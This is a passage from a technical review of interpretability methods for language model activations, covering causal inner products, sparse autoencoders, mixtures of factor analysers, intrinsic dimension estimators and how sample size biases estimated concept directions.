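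Park and colleagues use the model's output vocabulary as the reference. At its last layer, a language model has a vector λ for the context and a vector γ(y) for each possible next token y, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λᵀγ(y)). They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. For example, language and sex are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They look for an inner product aᵀMb that makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular.

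The derivation rests on an assumption about words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Learning that such a word is French should reveal almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Let the columns of a matrix G be the directions of enough separable concepts to span the space, each scaled to length 1. The argument then has three steps:

1. Perpendicular directions of length 1 satisfy GᵀMG = I, so M = (GGᵀ)⁻¹.
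2. By the assumption, the readings of different concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so GᵀM Cov(γ) MG is a diagonal matrix.
3. Substituting the first result into the second gives GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D, where D is also diagonal.

Nothing in the argument determines D. Park and colleagues set it to the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that every concept reading has the same variance across the vocabulary. The inner product is then

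⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b.

This gives the same result as whitening with the vocabulary covariance and then taking an ordinary dot product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the whitened form to study how separately a model represents different languages.

The method estimates the covariance from much more data than it uses for the concept directions. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the covariance comes from all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, each counted once. The concept directions come from 27 sets of word pairs. The smallest set has 4 pairs, such as "he" and "his", and the largest has 63, such as "album" and "albums". The male–female direction uses 11 pairs, and estimating the covariance from the whole vocabulary does not reduce the error from using so few. Both words in a pair must be single tokens, which excludes "princess". Some tokens also have several uses.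 For example, "est" is both a French word and a piece of "estuary".

The directions were still fairly consistent. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the difference within a pair lined up with the average difference of the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product, but in LLaMA-2 most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product too. The new inner product's advantage was much clearer in Gemma-2B. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenges this result and a related one on category hierarchies, arguing that such orthogonality appears "practically everywhere".

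The inner product also applies only to the last layer, and Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers to future work. Their assumption counts all vocabulary items equally. They note that it may fail for words drawn from natural text, where separable concepts can be correlated, so replacing their covariance with one from a corpus would need a new justification.

### Sparse autoencoders

A covariance matrix has only as many principal components as the activation has coordinates, and they must all be perpendicular. A model may represent many more concepts than that, with only a few present at any one token. Sparse autoencoders are based on this assumption. Lee and colleagues point out that much of the literature assumes the linear representation hypothesis to justify such tools, so the tools' output is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

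An autoencoder for 4,096-dimensional activations might learn a dictionary of 32,768 directions, each of length 1. For every activation x in the corpus, training goes through these steps:

1. Multiply x by a learned matrix to get one score for each direction.
2. Set negative scores to zero. Some versions also keep only the highest scores, for example the top 64.
3. Rebuild the activation as x̂ = Σ z_j d_j, where z_j is the score of direction d_j.
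4. Adjust the matrix and the directions to reduce |x − x̂|², plus a penalty on the scores in versions that don't limit their number directly.

A feature consists of a direction and its score. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the passages where its score is highest. The corpus affects the dictionary because a frequent pattern contributes to the error many times, while a rare one may not get its own direction.

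In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested how sparse autoencoders represent concepts that form curves. They trained five types of autoencoder on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of the Pile, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They then applied these autoencoders to nine concept sets, most of them built from a single template. The sets included about 900 colour codes, 150 temperatures, 199 years and 420 combinations of a weekday and a time. Like Park and colleagues, they combined a general estimate from a large corpus with estimates from small, controlled datasets.

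A dictionary could represent a curve in several ways. A small, fixed group of features could span the flat space containing the curve and be active at every point on it, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. Each feature could instead respond to one stretch of the curve. Or many overlapping features could represent the curve jointly, with no small subset sufficient, which they call dilution.

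To distinguish capture from dilution, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained most of the remaining variance. With capture, explained variance would level off once the number of features matched the dimension of the space containing the concept. It levelled off well beyond that point, which indicates dilution. When the concept was calendar years, some features responded to the final digit and became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Someone inspecting one of these features alone would have little reason to suspect an ordered timeline.

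Whether this counts as a failure depends on the concept. Bhalla and colleagues found features that each responded to one day of the week, and they treat the days as a continuous circle that the dictionary has divided. Experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest that the days are seven separate states. If so, one feature per day is a fair description of the activations, though it omits their calendar order.

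The next problem is to find which features belong together. Features on the same curve need not point in similar directions, so Bhalla and colleagues used the pattern of which ones are active at the same time. They set s_i to 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fitted an Ising model, originally a model of magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i).

The number h_i accounts for how often feature i is active overall. J_ij measures whether features i and j tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other features. Within a group, capture should produce positive values of J_ij and tiling should produce negative ones, so a large positive or negative value is evidence that the two features belong to the same concept.

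This measure and a simpler one based on joint activity were best at separating colours, weekdays and temperatures, with three features for each concept. The cosine between directions did not separate them. The test was small, with only nine features, but when the researchers applied the Ising method to a whole dictionary, it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also recovered a group they had not looked for, concerning measurement error and imprecision in science.

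Autoencoders of different types learned noticeably different feature directions from the same model. Their scores agreed much better when Bhalla and colleagues compared the autoencoders only on the points of one concept curve. A claim about the shape of such a curve is therefore safer than a claim that the model contains a particular feature.

### Mixtures of factor analysers

An autoencoder uses the same dictionary everywhere in activation space. A mixture of factor analysers divides the space into regions and gives each its own centre and its own directions of variation. A separate full covariance for every region would need far too much data, since each has 8.4 million distinct entries. Factor analysis reduces this by assuming that most of the variation in a region comes from a small number R of hidden factors. An activation in region k is

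x = μ_k + W_k z + ε,

where μ_k is the centre of the region, the R columns of W_k are its directions of variation, z holds the position along them, and ε is independent noise in each coordinate. The covariance of the region is W_kW_kᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances common to all regions. With R = 10 and 4,096 coordinates, the directions take 40,960 numbers per region.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, trained twelve such mixtures. They used two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten directions per region. Each mixture learned from 100 million activations from the Pile, or about 3,000 per region in the largest ones. The procedure has four steps:

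1. Group a random sample of 4 million activations around centres with K-means, a standard clustering method, and use the centres as starting values for μ_k.
2. Start with random directions, equal weights for all regions and a noise variance of 1.
3. Adjust all these values by gradient descent so that the observed activations become as probable as possible under the mixture.
4. For each activation, use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that it belongs to each region, then estimate its position z within the region.

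The method identifies the subspace spanned by the columns of W_k. The individual columns have no fixed meaning, because rotating them within that subspace leaves the covariance unchanged.

Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, while others covered a broad theme such as film genres. In Gemma, a larger share of regions was narrow when the mixture had more regions, but in Llama most stayed broad even in the largest mixtures. To check whether themes continue into neighbouring regions, Shafran and colleagues had a language model compare the theme of each of 670 regions with the themes of the three regions whose centres were nearest. At least one neighbour had the same theme in 61% of cases, at least two in 36%, and all three in 20%. A broad concept such as emotion therefore often extends over several regions, although we would need the rate for randomly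 chosen regions to judge how strong this pattern is.

They also compared the mixtures with published autoencoders on 50 activations per method. They measured how much of each decomposition was interpretable, weighting each part by its length, and reported 0.96 for mixtures and 0.29 for autoencoders. This comparison is biased towards the mixtures. A mixture splits an activation into two parts, a centre and an offset. The centre includes the mean common to all activations, which is large because of anisotropy. If the region is labelled correctly, this mean counts as interpretable even though it has nothing to do with that region. They also used different criteria to judge the parts from each method.

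Results conflict on whether autoencoders or mixtures reconstruct activations more accurately. Shafran and colleagues write that autoencoders had lower error in every setting, but by their figures the largest mixtures had lower error at two of the four layers. At layer 22 of Llama, the autoencoder did better, with an error of 0.038 compared with 0.045 for the largest mixture. Bhalla and colleagues, working at layer 19, found that a mixture explained about 55% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for their autoencoders. The two studies used different layers and training settings, so it is too early to say which method describes activations more accurately.

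It is also unclear how often separate regions are necessary. Shafran and colleagues tested whether methods could isolate a particular piece of information, using much smaller mixtures trained on the task prompts themselves. For facts about places, such as the continent, a single factor analyser did as well as a mixture. For the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, the single analyser scored 35% in Gemma and the mixture scored 80%. The mixture's score fell to 39% when only the centres of the regions were used, so most of the useful information for this task was in the variation within regions.

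Regions have a further disadvantage when several concepts vary at once. Suppose a token's activation is the sum of one part for the weekday and another for the language. With seven days and 30 languages, an additive dictionary needs 37 directions, while regions need 210 centres if each centre represents one combination. Bhalla and colleagues prove a general version of this for dictionaries made of points. If the points cover the combined activations closely, none of them can lie close to the curve of one concept alone, because each point also includes a contribution from the other concept. The directions within a mixture's regions reduce this problem, but its centres still represent combinations.

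### Why corpus averages do not identify causes

A large corpus can establish the geometry averaged over its text, including how much of the variance lies along a given direction, but this average depends on the mix of documents. Suppose a fraction p of the tokens is computer code, the rest is prose, and their mean activations are a distance D apart. The difference between code and prose then contributes p(1 − p)D² to the total variance, which is 0.25D² for an even mix and 0.09D² if a tenth is code. The direction between the two means could therefore be the first principal component in one corpus and rank much lower in another, even though the model is the same. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in a mixture of factor analysers, which may assign an activation from unfamiliar text to the nearest available region even when the fit is poor.

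A corpus average also can't show which factor causes a difference between two groups. In an example from Park and colleagues, French text is disproportionately about men, so a probe trained to recognise French could also learn to use the sex of the person described.

The same thing can happen to a difference in means. In the four-point example, suppose that 80% of the mentions of Monday have the form "On Monday" and 80% of the mentions of Tuesday have the form "Last Tuesday". The centroids are now (1.8, 0.4) and (3.2, 3.6). Their difference, (1.4, 3.2), is the true day direction, (−1, 2), plus 0.6 times the template direction, (4, 2). More text would make this estimate more precise but no closer to the day direction.

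If the researcher has recorded the form of each phrase, they can compare the days separately within "On" and "Last" phrases and then average the two differences, which recovers (−1, 2) exactly. This works only for factors that someone has labeled, and ordinary text always contains others. Gupta and colleagues replaced the day name in each real excerpt, which keeps the rest of the passage fixed without requiring a list of what it contains.

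## Finding out whether an estimate describes local or global structure

Researchers often summarise a cloud of activations by its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the activations vary. They usually estimate it from the distances between each activation and its nearest neighbours. The estimate describes local structure if those neighbours are other uses of the same word, and global structure, meaning how the model arranges words relative to one another, if they are different words. The formula is the same in both cases, so readers cannot tell from the number alone which structure a study has measured.

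### How neighbour distances give a dimension

The volume of a ball of radius r in d dimensions is proportional to r^d. If points fill the space evenly, doubling the radius around one of them multiplies its number of neighbours by about two on a line, four on a surface and 1,024 in ten dimensions. So in high dimensions, most of a point's neighbours are at nearly the same distance. Estimators use this relationship to infer d from how quickly the distances to successive neighbours grow.

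Let T_i be the distance from an activation x to its i-th nearest neighbour. The maximum-likelihood estimator, which Levina and Bickel introduced in 2004, uses the k nearest neighbours:

d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ log(T_k / T_i) ]⁻¹, where the sum runs from i = 1 to k − 1.

Suppose k is 4 and the distances are 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The three logarithms average 0.385, so the estimate is 2.6. If the distances are 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1, the logarithms average 0.059 and the estimate is 17. Researchers usually average the logarithms over all points before taking the inverse. A larger k reduces the random error but widens the neighbourhood, and the formula assumes that the density of points is roughly constant throughout it.

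TwoNN uses the smallest possible neighbourhood. In *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) use only the ratio μ = T_2 / T_1, where T_1 and T_2 are the distances from a point to its first and second nearest neighbours. If the density is constant, the first neighbour is equally likely to lie anywhere inside the ball of radius T_2, so the probability that μ exceeds t is t^(−d), where d is the intrinsic dimension. They compute μ for every point and let F(μ) be the share of points with a ratio no larger than μ. They then fit a line through the origin to −log(1 − F(μ)) against log μ and take its slope as the estimate of d.

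For 2,500 points on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, the slope was 2.01. Facco and colleagues leave out the largest 10% of the ratios because a few extreme values can dominate the fit. In a 20-dimensional test set with many outliers, leaving them out changed the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16.

*Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduces GRIDE, which extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours. It commonly compares a point's distances to its k-th and (k/2)-th nearest neighbours. The ball reaching the k-th neighbour should have about twice the volume of the ball reaching the (k/2)-th. In d dimensions, the ratio μ of the larger distance to the smaller therefore satisfies μ^d ≈ 2, so d ≈ log 2 / log μ. The full method finds the d that makes all the observed ratios most probable.

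The typical ratio is about 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.007 in a hundred, so when the dimension is high, small errors in the distances cause large errors in the estimate. All these estimators also tend to underestimate high dimensions, because the number of points needed to fill a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

### How k and the sample size set the scale

An estimate also depends on how far away the neighbours are. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points along a spiral curve in three dimensions and added a little noise to each coordinate. The curve is one-dimensional, but TwoNN estimated a dimension of 2.99 because noise accounted for most of the distance between nearest neighbours.

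Collecting more data can make this problem worse. Facco and colleagues generated 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. Subsets of about 1,000 points gave the expected dimension of 2, but larger subsets gave higher estimates as the distances between neighbours shrank towards the size of the noise. They therefore recommend looking for a plateau, a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stays constant.

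With GRIDE, researchers can examine larger scales by increasing k instead of discarding data. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), for example, tries values of k from 1 to 4,096 for each model and layer and selects one from a range where the estimate is stable. This stability shows that the result does not depend on the exact scale, but it does not show what kind of structure exists at that scale. In a sample of text, increasing k can also change which words are in the neighbourhood.

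### When the neighbours stop being the same word

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, tested how this affects the estimates. They took about 84 million four-sentence passages from WikiText-103 and cut each one off after a target word in the last sentence. They then built eleven datasets of 10,000 passages each. In the first, every passage ended in the same noun. The others had 25, 50, 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 different final nouns, with the same number of passages for each noun. The preceding text varied in all eleven datasets.

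They ran GRIDE at every layer of Qwen3-8B with k set to 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512. They repeated the analysis on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, DeepSeek 7B and four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

At each k, the datasets with few nouns had low estimates and those with many nouns had high ones. But among the datasets with few nouns, the estimate rose as the number of nouns fell. Among those with many nouns, the estimate rose with the number of nouns but soon levelled off.

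Simple counting predicts where the switch occurs. Let N be the number of samples, n the number of distinct nouns and m = N/n the number of samples per noun. Assume that the activations for each noun form their own cluster, so that an activation's nearest neighbours are the m − 1 other uses of the same noun. GRIDE compares neighbour k/2 with neighbour k, which leaves three possibilities:

- If k < m, both neighbours can be the same noun as the starting point. The estimate is local and describes how context changes one noun.
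- If k ≥ m but k/2 < m, the farther neighbour must be a different noun, while the nearer one can still be the same. The estimate mixes local and global structure.
- If k/2 ≥ m, both neighbours must be different nouns. The estimate is global and describes how the nouns are arranged.

The switch therefore begins at m = k (equivalently, n = N/k) and ends at n = 2N/k. With 10,000 samples, exactly one of the eleven datasets falls in the mixed range at each k.

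| k | Mixed range (number of nouns) | Dataset in that range |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 625 to 1,250 | 1,000 nouns |
| 32 | 313 to 625 | 500 nouns |
| 64 | 156 to 313 | 250 nouns |
| 128 | 78 to 156 | 100 nouns |
| 256 | 39 to 78 | 50 nouns |
| 512 | 20 to 39 | 25 nouns |

Osman and colleagues observed this pattern. At each k, a single dataset started near the low group in the early layers and joined the high group by the last ones. When they plotted the estimates against k/m, the curves for all six values of k nearly coincided. No dataset had a k/m between 0.8 and 1.28, so the experiment locates the start of the switch only to within that gap, which includes the predicted value of 1. They also found the pattern with the maximum-likelihood estimator and with a sample containing several parts of speech.

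The datasets also differ in word frequency, because a noun with 10,000 passages must be common, while a list of 10,000 nouns includes many rarer ones. But frequency cannot explain the switch, because the estimate for the dataset with 100 nouns is local at k = 64 and global at k = 256, although the activations are the same. Frequency could still affect the differences within each group. The four random draws that Osman and colleagues made for each dataset cannot show whether it does, because all four used the same nouns.

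They suggest that estimates in the local group rise with more samples per noun because a denser cloud shows more of the ways context changes the noun's representation. This agrees with the noisy plane, where adding points brought neighbours closer together and revealed smaller variations. Two words can therefore have different local estimates only because one has more samples.

The switch can also distort comparisons between layers. Many studies report a peak in dimension in the middle layers, and Osman and colleagues found it in both the local and the global estimates. Datasets in the mixed range also had a second, sharper peak near the end of the network. Osman and colleagues attribute this second peak to the change in neighbours, but a researcher with only one of these datasets might interpret it as a stage of processing.

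### Nouns and prepositions

Osman and colleagues also compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 samples of each and k = 128. The noun sample had more than 2,600 distinct words, with fewer than four samples each on average. That is far below k/2 = 64, so the noun estimate was global. The preposition sample had about 43 distinct words, with an average of 233 samples each, so most of its neighbourhoods could be local.

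Nouns appeared to have a higher dimension than prepositions at almost every layer when the noun estimate measured how thousands of nouns are arranged and the preposition estimate measured how context changes individual prepositions. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words from each class and 400 samples per word, both estimates were local and prepositions had the higher dimension.

The matched comparison suggests that context changes a preposition in more independent ways than it changes a noun. It does not show that prepositions as a class occupy more dimensions than nouns. Testing that would require both estimates to be global, for example by using 43 words from each class, 232 samples per word and k = 512, since k/2 = 256 is larger than the number of samples per word.

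The same counting applies to any groups that the activations form. In the set of 140 weekday prompts described earlier, each of the seven days appears in 20 templates. If the activations cluster by day, estimates describe local structure for k below 20 and global structure from k = 40. If they cluster by template, each cluster has only seven members, and the switch from local to global begins at k = 7. A researcher therefore has to check what neighbouring activations have in common, such as the day or the template.

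### Checking the neighbours

Osman and colleagues measured the same-word fraction, the share of an activation's k nearest neighbours that come from the same word. They set k to m − 1, where m is the number of activations per word, so the fraction would be 1 if every word formed a separate cluster. It was close to 1 in the early and middle layers but fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the final layers for the datasets with many nouns. Without clustering, it would be about 1/n for n nouns, or 0.001 for 1,000 nouns. Uses of the same word were therefore still much closer together in the final layers than they would be by chance, but the clusters overlapped.

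This overlap weakens only part of the counting argument. If k/2 ≥ m, there are too few samples of the same word to fill the neighbourhood, so the estimate must be global whatever the geometry. If k is below m, the estimate can be local but is not guaranteed to be. Anyone reporting local structure in a late layer should therefore measure the same-word fraction.

The neighbours also depend on the distance measure. *Meaning Contracts* (Godoy Ortiz, 2026) compared 1,200 sentences in five languages that express 40 properties, such as "hot", using cosine similarity after removing a few dominant principal components. Over a band of layers in each of four models, sentences about the same property were closest, then those about related properties, then those about unrelated ones.

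The order changed after whitening with the leading components. Literal translations were still closest, but freer paraphrases of the same property tended to be farther apart than sentences about different properties. Whitening shrinks the high-variance directions that separate concepts and stretches the directions along which paraphrases differ. The same k could therefore produce a mostly local neighbourhood before whitening and a mostly global one after it. The same-word fraction is informative only if it uses the same distances as the estimator.

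Researchers with a curated prompt set can avoid the problem by using its labels to measure the spread within each concept. Godoy Ortiz wrote 16 sentences for each phrase in a series. Making a phrase more specific, such as changing "report" to "environmental audit report", brought the representations of its sentences closer together than adding ordinary description did, as in "written dated report". This comparison measures local structure by design, although 16 sentences can reveal at most 15 directions of variation.

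### The objection that true dimension cannot rise

Even when we know which words are in a neighbourhood, the estimate may not be a dimension in the mathematical sense, and Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that it is not. They show that maximum likelihood, TwoNN and GRIDE are all meant to estimate the pointwise dimension, which is the limit of log P(x, r) / log r as r shrinks to zero, where P(x, r) is the probability that an activation falls within distance r of x.

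Their argument relies on most layers being Lipschitz, which means that there is a constant L such that the layer never makes two points more than L times as far apart as they were. Linear maps, common activation functions and normalization have this property. Standard self-attention, the operation that brings in information from other tokens, has it if the inputs are bounded. The proof then has three steps:

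1. A Lipschitz layer sends every point within distance r of x to a point within distance Lr of the output for x.
2. The output ball of radius Lr therefore contains at least as much probability as the input ball of radius r.
3. As r shrinks to zero, log L becomes negligible next to log r, so the dimension at the output cannot be higher than at the input.

Such a layer can lower the dimension of its input but cannot raise it. Yet when Schulte and Rügamer applied GRIDE to 10,000 WikiText prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, the estimated dimension rose in the early layers. They conclude that even the rises and falls in the estimates do not track the true dimension. They also point out that a language model can receive only a countable number of finite prompts, and a countable set of points has dimension zero, so by the strict definition the dimension is zero in every layer.

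This is a strong objection to treating the estimates as the true dimension, but a weaker one to using them at all, because the theorem concerns distances that shrink to zero and the estimates come from finite distances. Suppose 100 random points lie in a strip that is 1 unit long and 0.001 wide. The strip has two dimensions, but the estimate will be close to 1 because the points are much farther apart along the strip than across it. A layer that stretches the width by a factor of 1,000 is Lipschitz and leaves the true dimension at 2. The estimate rises from about 1 to about 2 because the variation across the strip, which was negligible, is now as large as the variation along it. Facco and colleagues designed TwoNN partly to count the directions along which data vary by a meaningful amount.

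The theorem also does not apply directly to activations from a single token position, because self-attention makes the final token's activation depend on the previous layer's activations at earlier tokens too. If every prompt ends in "Monday", the vectors for that token start out identical and spread apart as the model adds context. The theorem does not rule out a rise at this position, so the objection there depends on the countability argument.

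Schulte and Rügamer also investigated why the estimates rise. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes their ratio towards 1. For example, if distances of 10 and 12 become 20 and 22, the ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.1, and the approximate GRIDE estimate rises from 3.8 to 7.3. Layer width cannot be the cause, since it stays at 4,096, and average cosine similarity changed little between layers. The activations became longer, but scaling all distances equally would leave the ratios unchanged.

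The estimates closely followed an entropy measure of how evenly the variance is distributed over directions. Like the participation ratio, this entropy describes the whole cloud. Schulte and Rügamer therefore interpret a rise in the estimate as variance spreading over more directions, and they recommend reporting entropy as well. Their evidence is the similar shape of the two curves across layers, which does not establish that one causes the other.

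Estimates can still be useful for comparing two groups of activations at the same layer if the sample size, number of samples per word, k and distance measure are the same. A difference then indicates that the groups have different geometry at that scale. Comparisons between layers need more caution. An estimate of 15 is not evidence that a model uses 15 variables.

### Evenly spaced prompts

Maximum likelihood and TwoNN also assume random sampling, which many curated prompt sets violate. Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IDEST*, placed up to 200 points at equal intervals along a helix, which has dimension 1. Maximum likelihood did not recover the correct dimension, and the TwoNN estimate grew without limit as they added points.

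A straight line of evenly spaced points shows why. A point in the middle has a neighbour at the same distance on each side, so T_2 / T_1 = 1, its logarithm is zero, and TwoNN has to divide by zero. On a gentle curve the ratios are slightly above 1, which makes the estimate very large. The maximum likelihood estimator uses the distances to the k nearest neighbours, which on the line are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on. Its estimate is about 2.2 with k = 4, 1.4 with k = 10 and 1.2 with k = 20, so it approaches the true dimension of 1 slowly as k increases.

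An estimate may be high because of the values the researcher chose. This can happen with a sweep through every year of a century or every degree of temperature, or with the seven centroids of the days of the week. For a continuous concept, one remedy is to draw the values at random from the range instead of using equal steps.

Mordacq and colleagues used a different estimator, which Costa and Hero defined in 2006. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the points. Its length grows in proportion to n^((d − 1)/d), where n here is the number of points. One measures the length for random subsets of different sizes and plots its logarithm against log n. A slope of s gives the estimate d = 1/(1 − s). On a curve, the tree's length soon stops growing, so the slope approaches 0 and the estimate approaches 1. This estimator gave the correct answer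 for the helix. Mordacq and colleagues mainly applied it to image models. Because it needs subsets of several sizes, it is not useful for seven centroids.

### When local similarities determine a global shape

Under some conditions, similarities between close neighbours are enough to work out the distances between remote values. Modell and colleagues prove this for activations scaled to length 1, for which the squared distance between two points is 2 − 2cos. Besides the continuous one-to-one match described earlier, they assume that, for nearby values, the cosine depends only on the distance δ between the values:

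cos = g(δ²), where g(0) = 1 and g decreases at zero.

For small δ, 2 − 2cos is approximately −2g′(0)δ², so a short step of length δ in the concept becomes a step of length cδ between activations, where c = √(−2g′(0)). A long path is a sum of short steps with the same c, so its length among the activations is c times its length in the concept. This fails if g differs from one part of the concept to another.

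Modell and colleagues tested this on the dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. Path length along the embeddings correlated at 0.97 with calendar distance. The direct cosine similarity between distant dates did not match calendar distance, so comparing only those dates would have missed the relationship. The evidence for colours was weaker.

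The years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2-small did not fit at first, because recent years were farther apart than early ones. The correlation reached 0.99 when Modell and colleagues measured the distance between years by the difference in log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the one from 1900 to 1901. They introduced the scale after the simpler one failed, so the high correlation does not confirm a prediction made in advance. Both scales put the years in the same order, so the nearly perfect rank correlation reported earlier could not be used to distinguish between them.

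Path lengths also don't fully determine a shape. Coiling a straight wire, for example, doesn't change the distance along it between any two points. When Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral 7B's activations for days and months in three dimensions, the rings that look flat in two dimensions also bent along the third principal component.

They measured path lengths along the shortest routes through links between nearest neighbours, as Xu and colleagues did for personas, with just enough links to connect all the points. This method is fragile because a link created by noise, such as one between 1905 and 1995, becomes a shortcut for many routes between early and late years. Modell and colleagues report that researchers often have to remove such links by hand, and someone who knows what shape to expect may remove the links that don't fit it.

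A later method uses labels instead of neighbours. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, looks for smooth functions f_1(z), f_2(z) and so on of the concept value z that a linear probe can predict well from the activations. Each function must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A second regression finds the direction u_k in activation space that goes with each function, and the fitted shape is

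φ(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + … + u_d f_d(z).

Modell applied the method to Llama 2 7B, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books and the locations of 17,381 places in the United States. Half the examples were for fitting and half for testing. Combinations of five functions of time roughly separated the decades, and combinations of 32 functions of location picked out many of the states.

All the training examples contribute to the whole shape, so a false link cannot create a shortcut. However, the method assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the text. Release dates probably violate this assumption, because genres and artists also change from decade to decade. Part of the fitted timeline may therefore represent musical style.

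### When a direction holds only near one point

Even a well-established curve may have no single direction that represents an increase in the concept. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point in directions 154 degrees apart. A direction estimated from the first pair would therefore point almost backwards at Thursday. The direction of a very small change at any point on a smooth curve is the tangent, which turns continuously around a circle.

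*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) uses tangents to separate the linear parts of an activation from the curved parts. Suppose a model represents a concept as a·c, where c is a fixed vector and a is the concept's strength. Changing a moves the activation along c, so the activation lies in its own tangent space. On a circle centred at the origin, the tangent at a point is perpendicular to the line from the origin to that point, so projecting the point onto its tangent direction gives zero. If an activation is the sum of several nearly perpendicular parts, projecting it onto the tangent space should therefore keep the linear parts and remove much of the curved ones.

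They tested this in a small network with 16-dimensional activations. The network had learned to add numbers modulo 53, using two circles, and to reproduce a list of eight numbers, only two of them non-zero. When they kept only the tangent part of the activations, the network could still reproduce the list, but its accuracy at addition fell to chance. When they kept only the remainder, it could still add, but it reproduced the list poorly.

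The result depended on the method used to estimate the tangents. One method, which calculated how small changes to the network's input would move the activation, worked almost perfectly. PCA on the nearest neighbours was noisier because some neighbours came from other parts of the activation cloud. Neighbourhoods that mix points from different parts of the cloud can therefore distort estimates of direction as well as dimension.

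Mackey and colleagues then used the input-based tangents in Qwen2.5 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. They converted the full activation, its tangent part and the remainder into separate rankings of words, and checked the rank of a word that the model should have been representing, such as an intermediate answer. In Qwen, the typical rank over six tests was 462 for the full activation, 137 for the tangent part and 9,609 for the remainder, where lower is better. The corresponding ranks in Llama were 24, 19 and 279. On arithmetic, however, the remainder did better than the full activation in OLMo, and neither part did as well as the full activation in Llama.

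These results suggest that much of the information tested is stored linearly, though arithmetic may be an exception. But the conversion into words is a linear map, which may favour information stored linearly. The tangent estimates are also uncertain in large models. In OLMo, the tangent spaces from the two methods overlapped only slightly more than random ones would.

The projection also depends on where the origin is. The points (t, 2) form a straight line with the same direction everywhere, but the point (0, 2) has no component along that direction, so the test would wrongly treat the line as curved. A more direct check is to estimate the direction between neighbouring values at several places and measure the angles between these directions. If they are parallel, one vector can represent the concept over the whole range, but if they turn, each applies only near the values that produced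 it. Such turning is probably why the probe that Sarfati and colleagues trained to distinguish means of 300 and 350 became less accurate further along their curve.

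## How sample size biases directions, dimensions and similarity scores

A study with too few activations can give a wrong answer even if they come from the right population. With a small sample, an estimated concept direction is partly random, centroids look too far apart, a cloud of activations seems to have fewer dimensions than it has, and unrelated models seem similar. Researchers can estimate roughly how large these errors will be with fairly simple formulas, but the formulas assume independent random draws, and prompts from one template or tokens from one article are not independent.

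### Directions and distances between centroids

Suppose the true mean activations of two concept values differ by a vector δ. A researcher estimates δ with the difference in means, d, using n activations for each value. Let Σ be the covariance of the activations for one value, and assume it is the same for both. Its trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the variances over all coordinates, which is also the average squared distance between an activation and its true mean. The error then follows in four steps:

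1. Each centroid misses its true mean by a random error with an average squared length of tr Σ/n.
2. The two errors are independent, so d = δ + e, where |e|² averages 2 tr Σ/n.
3. In a space with thousands of dimensions, e is usually almost perpendicular to δ, unless the activations scatter mainly along δ. By Pythagoras, |d|² ≈ |δ|² + 2 tr Σ/n.
4. The cosine between d and δ is therefore about |δ|/|d|, or

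cos² ≈ |δ|² / (|δ|² + 2 tr Σ/n).

The error depends on how widely the activations scatter compared with the distance between the two means, and the number of dimensions does not appear in the formula. In the table, |δ|² = 10 and tr Σ = 100, so a typical activation is about three times as far from its own mean as the two means are from each other.

| Activations per value | Cosine with the true direction | Squared distance between centroids (true value 10) | Apparent turn between two steps on a straight line |
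|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.71 | 20 | 76° |
| 200 | 0.95 | 11 | 30° |
| 2,000 | 0.995 | 10.1 | 10° |

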